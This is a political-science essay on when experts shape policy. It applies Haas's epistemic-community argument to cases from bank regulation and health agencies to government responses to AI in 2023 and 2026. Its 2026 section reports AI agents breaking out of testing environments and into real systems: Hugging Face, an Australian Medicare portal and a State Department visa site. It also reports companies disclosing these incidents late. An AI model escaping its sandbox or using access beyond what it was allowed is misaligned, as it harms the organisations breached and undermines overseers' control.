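Haas admits that the contributors to his special issue disagreed about why leaders seek advice. Some, drawing on organisation theory, presumed that decision makers look for information and defer to whoever can provide credible technical advice. Others, drawing on political research, presumed that leaders defer only to advice that helps them pursue their existing aims and gain allies. If the second group is right, a shock changes which experts are useful to a leader but not what the leader wants. The experts are useful even if the policy fails, because the leader can share the blame with them.

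In reply, Haas says that leaders may not know which policy would serve their political interests, so they can't just pick the experts who favour it. The authority they give experts may also outlast the crisis. Experts whom a leader brings in to justify a decision may then steer policy towards aims the leader never had.

All of this could happen, but Haas's argument doesn't show how often it does. The best evidence would come from leaders who followed advice that hurt their own interests. If the mayor strips the paint and loses the landlords' money, she probably didn't consult the specialists just for political cover.

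Uncertainty can also be a reason to do nothing. Haas concedes that decision makers may use statistics to justify a policy of "wait and watch", which leaves the responsibility to their successors. He doesn't reply to this directly, but his list of services that experts provide suggests an answer: they can spell out the consequences of inaction. Once the specialists estimate how many more children the paint will poison each month, the mayor can't easily present waiting as the cautious choice. This doesn't work when the experts can't estimate the harm from delay, which is most likely when a problem is new and poorly understood. Those are also the conditions in which Haas expects experts to have the most influence.

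### Which experts reach the decision makers?

A leader who wants advice may have several groups of experts to choose from. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments around the world turned to experts, much as Haas would predict. But *Shadow expertise*, a conference paper by Löblová, describes alternative advisory groups that also emerged in the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. Haas acknowledges that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments have tended to decide on political rather than technical grounds.

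He thinks that an epistemic community's credentials and tests of validity limit the influence of other groups. These may be enough to exclude an unqualified person who claims to have a cure for lead poisoning, but they don't help a minister choose between two groups of professors.

Toke and Ronald Krebs argue that scholars too often assume experts have access to decision-makers. Krebs accepts that experts may dominate decisions on technical matters, such as the effects of pollution, but doubts that leaders learn from them about the basic issues of international politics. Cross replies that many epistemic communities are already inside government, where access is not a problem. Governments also create such groups, as the European Commission has done by bringing together "wise men" to advise it on subjects such as security research.

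This is a good reply to Toke and Krebs, but on this account the experts had access because of their posts rather than their knowledge. Cross also suggests that experts may have to establish themselves before a crisis to have a voice during it. If so, a crisis would mostly help people whom officials already know.

### Persuasion, bargaining and posts

If Sebenius is right that experts have to bargain like everyone else, a leader may adopt their policy without changing her mind. For example, the mayor might strip the paint only because the tenants' union has promised her its votes.

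Haas can accept some of this, because he counts building coalitions as part of experts' work. But bargaining and persuasion have different results when circumstances change. If the union later backs another candidate, a mayor who was stripping lead paint only to win its votes will probably stop, while one persuaded that lead is ruining her budget will continue.

Governments that experts have sincerely persuaded may still adopt different policies. Haas notes that governments have responded differently to the same agreed evidence, and cites studies of how the United States, Britain and Canada regulated pesticides. He suggests that the organisations that spread knowledge may matter as much as the knowledge itself, and that its use in policy depends on whether the experts can gain and exercise bureaucratic power. This view is closer to that of his critics than his emphasis on ideas suggests.

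It is less clear whether experts keep their influence. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis studied the specialists who persuaded governments to include services in world trade talks, and found that their influence declined once governments had accepted the idea. But Haas expects an established group to stay until another crisis casts doubt on its advice. The two views are compatible if we separate the experts from their policy. The trade specialists' loss of influence mattered less because governments had already taken up their idea, while experts who lose their posts before a government has acted are in a much worse position.

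### Cross's conditions for persuasion

The five conditions that Belfield applied to AI researchers come from Cross's list of twelve. The right-hand column of the table relates her conditions to Haas's argument.

| Cross's heading | Experts are more likely to persuade when | What it affects in Haas's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Scope conditions | the issue is complex or new; it is both uncertain and politically prominent; decision makers are unhappy with past policies | whether leaders look for advice |
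| Political opportunity | experts have access to all the top decision makers they need; they anticipate what others will want and do | whether the advice reaches leaders |
| Phase of the policy process | experts try to shape the first debate rather than the final decision; they work on the technical stages rather than on broad political beliefs | whether the advice comes at a useful time |
| Coalition building | competing networks are less united or less sure of their aims; the experts share strong professional norms and high status | whether leaders listen to these experts or to their rivals |
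| Coherence of the policy field | respected quantitative data exist; the issue concerns nature rather than society; the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions | whether leaders find the advice convincing and usable |

The list comes from separate studies and doesn't show how much each condition matters or how many of them experts need. Some of the conditions conflict with each other. Political prominence makes leaders pay attention, but it also attracts opponents and can turn a technical question into a party dispute.

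The last condition in the table is a problem for Haas's argument. If a shock disrupts old routines, experts should be able to win support for ideas that don't fit existing institutions. If they succeed mainly with ideas that do fit, leaders may be choosing the advice they find least disruptive.

Löblová's doctoral thesis, *Halted Diffusion* (2016), criticises such lists for mixing up the circumstances in which experts succeed, the steps they take to succeed and the characteristics of their groups. For example, the newness of an issue is a circumstance, while gaining access is a step the experts have to complete. She recommends following the steps to see where an attempt fails.

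### Kingdon's policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different account of timing in his 1984 book on how issues reach the political agenda. Specialists develop and promote proposals all the time, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Public attention shifts from one problem to another, and elections and changes in public mood make politicians more or less willing to act. Now and then a problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. It may close quickly, so someone has to present the proposal as a solution to the problem before it does.

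In Haas's account experts answer leaders' questions, but in Kingdon's they often have a solution before leaders see a problem. Löblová stresses that, for Kingdon, problems often emerge to fit solutions, and that experts can help by persuading politicians to see a situation as a problem. For example, the lead specialists might have drafted their paint-stripping scheme ten years earlier to create jobs, and after the poisonings they could present it as a health measure.

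In Kingdon's account, the mayor may just need something to announce by Friday, and she doesn't have to learn anything about her interests. The account also suggests that experts who start work on a proposal after the shock will often be too late, and that a shock may change nothing if the politics are unfavourable.

Both accounts can be true of the same case. Kingdon's explains why a government acted when it did and why a particular proposal was available, while Haas's explains why the proposal might have changed the government's aims. If a proposal is older than the crisis, that supports Kingdon's account of the timing but doesn't show whether anyone was persuaded.

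### Bank regulation after 2008

Financial regulation is a good example of a prepared solution. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, had argued for years that this overlooked dangers to the financial system as a whole. A bank that sells assets in a falling market may be acting prudently, but if every bank sells at once, prices collapse and they all suffer. Banks also tend to lend too freely in a boom, when loans look safe, and too little in a slump.

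The economists' alternative was macroprudential regulation, which means regulating banks to keep the whole financial system stable. The political economist Andrew Baker described in 2013 how these ideas moved from the margins of official thinking to its centre after the crash. In 2010 the international agreement Basel III included a buffer of extra capital that regulators can require in a boom and release in a slump. The buffer is normally up to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $100 billion of such assets might need another $2.5 billion of capital during a boom.

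The case supports the claim that shocks matter. Before 2008, the economists already had their knowledge and their posts at a respected official institution, but these hadn't been enough to get their ideas widely adopted. The crisis changed what governments were willing to do. We can't tell from this case whether knowledge or position mattered more, because the economists had both before and after the crisis.

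The economists also don't deserve credit for everything that followed. The public was furious with the banks, and governments would probably have demanded more capital from them whatever anyone in Basel had written. The economists' influence is easier to see in the form of the new rules. Without the economists, governments might have chosen a higher requirement that stayed the same in good years and bad.

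### A Czech failure and a Polish success

Researchers who study only successful experts can't tell which of the experts' actions led to their success, because unsuccessful experts may have done the same things. Löblová therefore compared Poland, which created an agency for health technology assessment in 2005, with the Czech Republic, which discussed creating one between 2011 and 2013 and then dropped the idea. Such agencies weigh the medical, economic, ethical and other effects of treatments, usually to help decide which ones public funds should pay for. Most of Western Europe had them by the mid-2000s, but few countries in Central and Eastern Europe did.

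The two countries had similar health systems, strong health ministries and similar relations with the European Union, so these factors could not easily explain the difference. Löblová used documents and interviews with 66 people involved in health policy to trace four steps derived from Haas. Experts had to form a community, promote their policy, gain power inside the bureaucracy and convince the decision makers.

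The Polish experts completed all four. They had formed a community by about 2002 and trained officials from the health ministry and the national insurance fund. In 2004 one of their leaders, Rafał Niżankowski, became deputy health minister and filled a working group with several of his allies. He lost the job that December but later returned to the group, and a former employee of his stayed at the ministry as the group's vice-chairman. The health minister signed the order creating the agency in September 2005. The government changed a month later, but the next minister carried out the plan.

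The Czech experts got nearly as far. They organised conferences and training, and in 2011 one of their allies, Pavel Vepřek, became an adviser to the health minister. He persuaded the minister, and by 2012 a ministry council was preparing a law. Then the government fell in June 2013. The next two ministers did not object to health technology assessment, but the experts lost their access. Some lost their posts or were sidelined, and others saw that the new leadership wasn't interested.

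The process therefore failed at access, after the experts had already convinced one minister. In Haas's version, experts could either gain bureaucratic power or keep teaching decision makers from outside. Löblová found that teaching achieves little unless someone with the power to decide is listening, and she concludes that access is essential, whether through a post or informal contact.

She also replaces uncertainty with a broader condition, decision makers' demand for expert advice. The European Union was pressing Polish ministers over delays in approving new medicines, and a court ruling had made them clarify which treatments public insurance covered. Neither problem was a sudden crisis that they couldn't understand, and an agency looked like an answer to both. In the Czech Republic, hospitals were buying expensive scanners without any control. The minister who took office in January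 2014 set up a simple advisory committee within three months to deal with this, so he no longer needed the experts' more elaborate plan.

Policymakers' demand for advice explains more about experts' influence than uncertainty does, but the explanation can be circular. If our only evidence that a minister wanted advice is that he took it, we can't use his wanting it to explain why he took it. Löblová partly avoids this by naming reasons for demand that a researcher can look for separately, such as an urgent problem or a need to make a decision look legitimate.

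Timing and legal form may also explain part of the difference. The Polish agency needed only a minister's signature, and got it a month before the government changed. The Czech experts were still working on legislation when their government fell. A simpler legal route might have let them set up their agency before they lost their access.

The Czech experts also faced more opposition than the Polish case might suggest. Löblová's thesis describes the Czech insurers mainly as uninterested. But *Who's afraid of institutionalizing health technology assessment (HTA)?*, the published article on the Czech case, which draws on 34 interviews, reports that the insurers and the medical device industry opposed an agency. Only the experts themselves were strongly in favour, so a new minister who dropped the plan would have disappointed few other people.

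After their defeat, the Czech experts stopped holding events for policymakers and turned to other subjects, and their community broke up or became inactive. The Polish community grew, partly because the new agency and the consultancies around it gave its members work. Official posts helped preserve the Polish expert group as well as its policy.

In *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, Löblová (2018) observes that public health experts who fail to influence policy tend to blame their own communication and try to explain themselves better. Better explanations would have done little for the Czech experts, because their new ministers already thought health technology assessment was a good idea.

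## How governments responded to ChatGPT and to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Two events since 2022 have shaken governments' confidence that they understood AI. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write fluent answers to almost any question. Its release showed ministers that AI had advanced much further than most of them had realised. In 2026 the public learned that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. If Haas is right, both events should have led governments to seek out experts, accept their explanation of the problem and give them posts.

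### Britain in 2023

The British government's AI policy, set out in a March 2023 white paper, left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law for the time being. But nobody in government could say what the next generation of models would be able to do, and the companies building them couldn't reliably predict it either.

On 13 April, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who co-wrote a well-known annual report on the field, published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the *Financial Times*. He argued that a few companies were racing to build systems they didn't understand, with hardly any democratic oversight and too few people working on alignment. His most radical proposal was "the Island", a secure facility where experts would do all the work on such systems. Trying to build them anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing would leave the Island until its makers had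 proved it safe.

About nine weeks later the government made Hogarth chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce had £100 million, and Hogarth reported to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary.

The government announced the taskforce in March, a month before Hogarth's essay appeared, largely to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage businesses and public services to use the technology. Britain would therefore have had a taskforce without Hogarth, but perhaps not one that concentrated on safety. By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. This change of purpose is the development most likely to reflect the experts' influence.

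It's hard to say which experts deserve credit for Sunak's decisions, because safety researchers and company leaders were telling him much the same thing. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and the official account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks discussed. Researchers and company heads also signed public warnings that spring.

In June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. It took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The participants also backed a scientific report on AI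 risks led by Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair.

The prevailing view at Bletchley was that the most advanced models posed the gravest danger, and that governments first needed to be able to examine them. People who worked on AI's existing harms had less success, and many complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers AI already affected.

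Sunak accepted the experts' account of the problem but only some of their remedies, and the Island proposal made no progress. A week before the summit he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He treated the experts' uncertainty as a reason to fund research and delay legislation. The plan also suited his ambition, announced in June, to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation. A summit and an institute gave the country a leading role without imposing any legal burden on the companies he hoped to attract.

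### The United States in 2023

In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them. After ChatGPT, officials added the dangers of very capable models to these concerns.

The Biden administration began by talking to AI companies. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. In July seven companies made non-binding promises to let outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies made the same promises in September.

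On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that made part of this compulsory. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government and hand over its safety test results. No model known at the time had needed that many. Biden's lawyers based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence, so he didn't need a new law from Congress.

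That December, *Politico* reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that works largely for the US government, had played a key part in drafting the order, including the reporting requirements. Its sources were a researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. If the report is right, people outside government supplied some of the order's most consequential text, which is stronger evidence of influence than a meeting or a favourable speech.

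But the case doesn't show that expertise can shape policy without official position. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had been a White House official until 2022, so he knew how the White House worked and whom to talk to. RAND had also received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The reporting requirements resembled Open Philanthropy's priorities, so RAND's influence is hard to separate from its funder's.

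The White House might also have written some reporting rule without RAND's help, since the companies had already promised to test their models and share information. Much of the rest of the order, on discrimination, workers and privacy, continued the agenda of the *Blueprint*. RAND most plausibly influenced the technical details, such as which models the rule covered and what their makers had to disclose.

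Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, oversaw the administration's work on AI. One of its main advisers, Ben Buchanan, was a Georgetown University scholar of AI and security who had joined the administration in 2021. Biden gave no newcomer a role as prominent as Hogarth's. The most influential American experts in 2023 had mostly entered or left government before ChatGPT was released.

### How attention faded by the Paris summit

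At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Sunak lost an election in July 2024, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

Three weeks later the third summit, called the AI Action Summit, met in Paris, and its French hosts gave much of their attention to investment. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About sixty countries supported the final declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

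By the Paris summit, the experts knew more than they had at Bletchley. Bengio's full report, with contributions from almost a hundred specialists, had come out less than two weeks earlier, and models had become considerably more capable. Yet governments paid less attention as the evidence accumulated, which is hard to explain if they respond mainly to knowledge.

This probably had several causes. No disaster had followed ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people had got used to chatbots. A cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had just made many American politicians more worried about falling behind China than about developing AI too quickly. The new president had also promised during his campaign to cancel Biden's order.

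The order's legal form partly explains why it was cancelled, since one president can undo another's order with a signature. But a minister's signature also created the Polish health agency, which survived a change of government because the next minister wanted it. Biden's experts had put their views into the order but hadn't persuaded the next president or his party to keep it.

### What happened in 2026

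In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar incidents, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, leaders were uncertain about what AI might one day do. In 2026 they knew that agents had broken into computer systems, but they did not know how many incidents the companies had kept quiet, who was legally responsible, or whether it would happen again.

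Governments needed experts to explain some of what they didn't know, such as why the agents had misbehaved. This is the kind of interpretation Haas describes. But much of what governments didn't know was factual information that the companies already had. A government can get that information by requiring companies to report incidents, without first changing its view of the technology. This may be why reporting rules became the most popular response in both Washington and Canberra.

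### The White House Accord

The Trump administration had chosen a voluntary approach before the break-ins became public. In early June, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) described an order under which companies could give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a release.

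In September, under pressure to do more, Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar. He promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, according to MeriTalk, and said the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with anything bad.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The same day, he ordered the government to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Several executives who attended the meeting did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

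The signatories promised four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they did not hack into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, would check that this monitoring worked. An independent board committee would receive the results and make sure the company fixed any problems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a further sentence that left open whether these steps would eventually become law.

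AI safety researchers had long asked for outside evaluation and for companies to monitor their models' alignment, so the accord shows that their ideas had reached a president who had previously called fears about AI a "hoax". But the accord lacks the parts that would make those ideas effective against an unwilling company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. A company can choose its own examiner and negotiate what the examiner looks at.

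The accord is also weak evidence that outside experts persuaded Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many people who believe in external evaluation, and their leaders were present. The companies may have offered Trump safeguards they were already planning, and he may have accepted because the safeguards required nothing of him and made regulation look less necessary.

### The Super Intelligence Force

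On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its four leaders, who report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. He is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other three are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

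None of the four became known through AI safety research, but they all hold substantial power through their main jobs, so the force can act if its members agree. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether the new role would include setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models.

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started the force's 120-day term, which would end on about 12 February 2027. The leaders divided the work among three committees. Michael leads on reporting and response, Kupor on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson on law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews, leader tells CNBC*. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross,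 run a separate group on carrying out the accord.

The task force plans to consult AI companies, other parts of industry, consumer and civil liberties groups, and federal and state law enforcement, according to the White House account of the meeting quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The list doesn't mention university researchers or independent evaluators, though the task force might still consult them under one of the broader categories. Leaving them out is odd, because independent researchers had found some of the break-ins before the companies disclosed them.

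The closest thing to a formal request for scientific advice is a report that the force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". AI safety experts would probably have chosen the same subjects.

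Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that almost all of the council's first thirteen members were current or former heads of technology companies. Only one, the physicist John Martinis, worked at a university, whereas eight of the fifteen members in Trump's first term were university scientists. The thirteen include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who both signed the accord. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the council, will lead the study.

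These people know a lot about technology and business, and the council, which can have up to 24 members, may ask outsiders for help. But some members run companies that the report could recommend regulating.

### From October to December

The administration's position on reporting became somewhat firmer after the first meeting. The White House said the meeting had not discussed new laws or rules, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Two days later, Clayton explained why the force was considering mandatory reporting, giving as an example 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through a State Department website during testing (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

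This is the closest American officials came to changing their minds because of new information. But they seem to have learned from the incident itself, and Clayton, a former financial regulator, didn't need AI expertise to know that companies should report their failures promptly.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations involving AI. Its founding memo, summarised in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), emphasises criminals and foreign states that misuse the technology. The task force must also advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". At a meeting of the Super Intelligence Force a week later, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents, and members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services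 to report attacks without fear of legal trouble.

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date. Outsiders can check whether the companies do these things, which was hardly possible with the original one-page text, though the only penalty for missing a deadline is embarrassment.

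Congress may want to go further than the force. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. He works for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that wants stronger AI rules, so his reading of the election as partly a vote about AI deserves some caution. More usefully, he points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that Trump opposed would need as many as 40 Republican representatives and at least 11 senators from outside the Democrats' 56. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could attract majorities of that size, but expects a strong general AI law to struggle.

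### Australia's response

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal connected to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government in September by writing to a public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach as minor, but the delay embarrassed both OpenAI and the government.

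Parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before ministers knew about the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before it in early October, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese its early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and to let companies train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee included members of both main parties, which made its advice harder to dismiss as opposition politics.

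Albanese had also ordered a rapid review. His department ran it with several other bodies, including the Australian AI Safety Institute and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity. On 10 November he accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The government now plans a regulator that can test models independently and impose large penalties, and it is considering a new criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious harm by their AI systems.

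Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on incident reporting, in which the reviewers asked the government only to "consider" making it mandatory. Some headlines made this sound more settled. The experts have attention and a promise that their recommendations will be adopted, but no statute has been passed yet.

The government had still changed its position considerably. In 2024 it proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI, but in December 2025 it shelved them and chose to rely mainly on existing laws. Less than a year later it was promising a dedicated regulator. The Medicare breach probably explains the timing, but officials had been working on compulsory rules for years, much as Kingdon would expect.

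The government published the recommendations without the findings behind them, so it is unknown how much the AI Safety Institute contributed. The institute's specialists may have written the most important passages or only checked the technical ones. But the institute had a place in the review because it was already part of the government, which supports Cross's suggestion that experts need to establish themselves before a crisis.

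### How well Haas's argument fits

The table compares the four responses with Haas's premises. The entries are judgements, and the two for 2026 could change when the American force reports and the Australian government introduces a bill.

| Haas's premise | Britain, 2023 | United States, 2023 | United States, 2026 | Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shock made leaders doubt their understanding | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it | Yes, at least about whether existing law was enough |
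| They turned to AI safety experts | Yes, and to company heads | Yes, among many others | Mostly to companies and officials | Partly, through the AI Safety Institute |
| Their aims changed | Towards safety testing, but not regulation | Towards reporting rules for advanced models | Hardly, except on incident reporting | Towards a dedicated regulator |
| Experts gained posts | Yes | Few new ones | None among the force's leaders | Too early to tell |

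Haas's argument fits Britain best. Sunak's government didn't understand the technology, brought in people who did, changed its taskforce's purpose in ways they favoured, and gave them a permanent institution. Even there, Sunak followed the experts' advice when it matched what he already wanted, but not when it would have required him to restrict companies.

The idea that larger shocks give experts more influence fits the United States in 2026 worst. The break-ins did far more visible damage than ChatGPT's release, but Trump's response has so far been less demanding than Biden's. Both presidents began with voluntary promises from companies. Biden added binding rules because he believed in regulating AI, while Trump thinks that rules would help China win. CNN (2026) reports that Trump ranks staying ahead of China and protecting the economic gains from AI above the public's worries about it.

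The comparison is a little unfair to Trump, because Biden took about three months to go from the companies' promises to his order, and the same period after the accord ends in January 2027. Trump may still surprise people, but his force's leaders, science advisers and list of groups to consult are what one would expect from a president who wanted to reassure voters without slowing the industry down.

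Leaders' prior aims explain Australia's response less well. Albanese's government promised special AI rules only eleven months after deciding against them, though its general outlook hadn't changed. Its 2024 proposals make it plausible that it had always been open to regulation and had lacked only public support. But an explanation based on whichever earlier aim fits the outcome can't be wrong, so it doesn't explain much.

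A difference in interests may be a better explanation. AI agents had interfered with both governments' websites, and both governments were dealing with the same few companies. But those companies are mostly American, so strict rules would threaten jobs, investment and strategic advantage in the United States much more than in Australia. OpenAI had also told the Australian committee that it would support mandatory reporting, which removed one obvious source of opposition to that proposal.

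Prior aims also can't explain why Trump acted at all. He dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, and without the summer's break-ins he presumably would not have asked companies to monitor their models' alignment. The break-ins forced him to respond, and his aims then shaped the response and the choice of people to carry it out. Mandatory incident reporting will be a good test of whether experts can change his position. He has repeatedly rejected new rules, so if the council or the force recommends it and he agrees, advice will have moved him at least a little.

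## Whether position or expertise matters more: evidence from other fields

Governments have dealt with advanced AI for only a few years, and the experts who shaped their responses often had knowledge, contacts and official positions together. Other fields have longer records, and researchers have run experiments in a few of them.

One claim is that expertise persuades wherever it comes from, so a sound analysis changes policy about as much when a university produces it as when a ministry's own staff write it. The competing claim is that a good analysis changes nothing unless the expert, or an ally who already understands the subject, has a government job from which to act on it. If the second claim required only that some official act on the analysis, it would be true by definition, because only officials can make policy.

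Haas leans towards the second claim, since he ties experts' lasting influence to bureaucratic power. He also had reason to doubt that a government post is enough to give experts influence. The US government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983, yet the studies he reviewed found that scientists had at most a slight and passing influence on American policy. Many of those staff presumably designed aircraft or forecast the weather, so the figures are weak evidence about scientists in posts that shape policy.

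### How economists matter

Economists have had more success in government than most experts, and people still argue about why. In *Do Economists Make Policies?* (2014), the sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman divided economists' influence into professional authority, institutional position and shared ways of thinking. Professional authority is the standing that makes a minister listen to an economics professor about inflation. Institutional position means jobs in central banks, finance ministries and similar bodies. The shared ways of thinking include habits, such as weighing costs against benefits, and tools, such as the statistics governments use to measure growth.

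The last of these fits neither claim. In 1981 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them. An official who has never met an economist must put a value on the illnesses a rule would prevent, and may drop the rule if the costs exceed the benefits. No economist has persuaded that official, and the official needn't be an economist. OUPblog's *The Influence of Economists on Public Policy* (2015), a short version of the argument, concludes that economists matter even though policymakers often ignore their advice.

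Official posts helped to spread this way of thinking in the first place. Berman's later history, *Thinking Like an Economist*, describes how economists from the RAND Corporation joined the Pentagon in 1961 and compared weapons by what each dollar bought. In 1965 President Johnson told civilian agencies to adopt similar methods, so they needed people who could apply them. But political leaders may also have welcomed the method because it suited them. LPE Project's *When It Comes to the History of Economics*, a discussion of Berman's work, lists "channeling the inclinations of those in power" as one of the services government economists provide.

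### Teaching Brazilian mayors about tax letters

The best evidence that outsiders can change policy with information alone comes from Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 1,818 mayors who attended a training convention in late 2016. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their local taxes. A Brazilian instructor showed a sample letter, described trials in which such letters had raised payments, and handed out a summary. The other 937 mayors got no invitation.

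Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the town halls without knowing which group each town belonged to. About 32% of towns in the uninvited group sent reminders. Attending the session raised a town's chance of sending them by about 10 percentage points. Some 334 mayors attended, so the session probably led about 34 towns to send reminders they would not otherwise have sent. The 10-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points. But the effect was about the same size in the answers of tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to please the researchers.

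This result counts against the strict version of the second claim, because the instructor and the researchers held no post in any of these towns. It doesn't fully establish the first claim, because a national association of municipalities that the mayors trusted hosted the session, and the organisers presented it as the work of that association and researchers at Columbia and Harvard. The letters were also cheap, easy to send and not very controversial, which is partly why the researchers chose them. Hjort and colleagues add that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

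The researchers separately tested whether politicians take evidence seriously. They asked 764 local officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then offered them the results of a real study in exchange for tickets in a prize lottery. The officials gave up tickets worth about $36 on average to see the findings. Those who saw them generally moved their guesses towards the results, and by more when the study was larger. About a quarter didn't change their guesses at all, though rounding may account for some of these. On average, the officials did not favour findings that agreed with what they already thought.

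This is some evidence against the view that leaders only want experts who will confirm their plans. But few politicians' careers depend on the size of a preschool programme's effect, and the researchers measured beliefs only minutes after the officials read the results.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

American cities responded much less to evidence they had helped produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply psychology. In a typical trial, a city sent some residents a clearer letter about an unpaid bill and checked whether they were more likely to pay than residents who didn't get it. City staff helped design the letters, lawyers approved them, and the team presented the results to city leaders.

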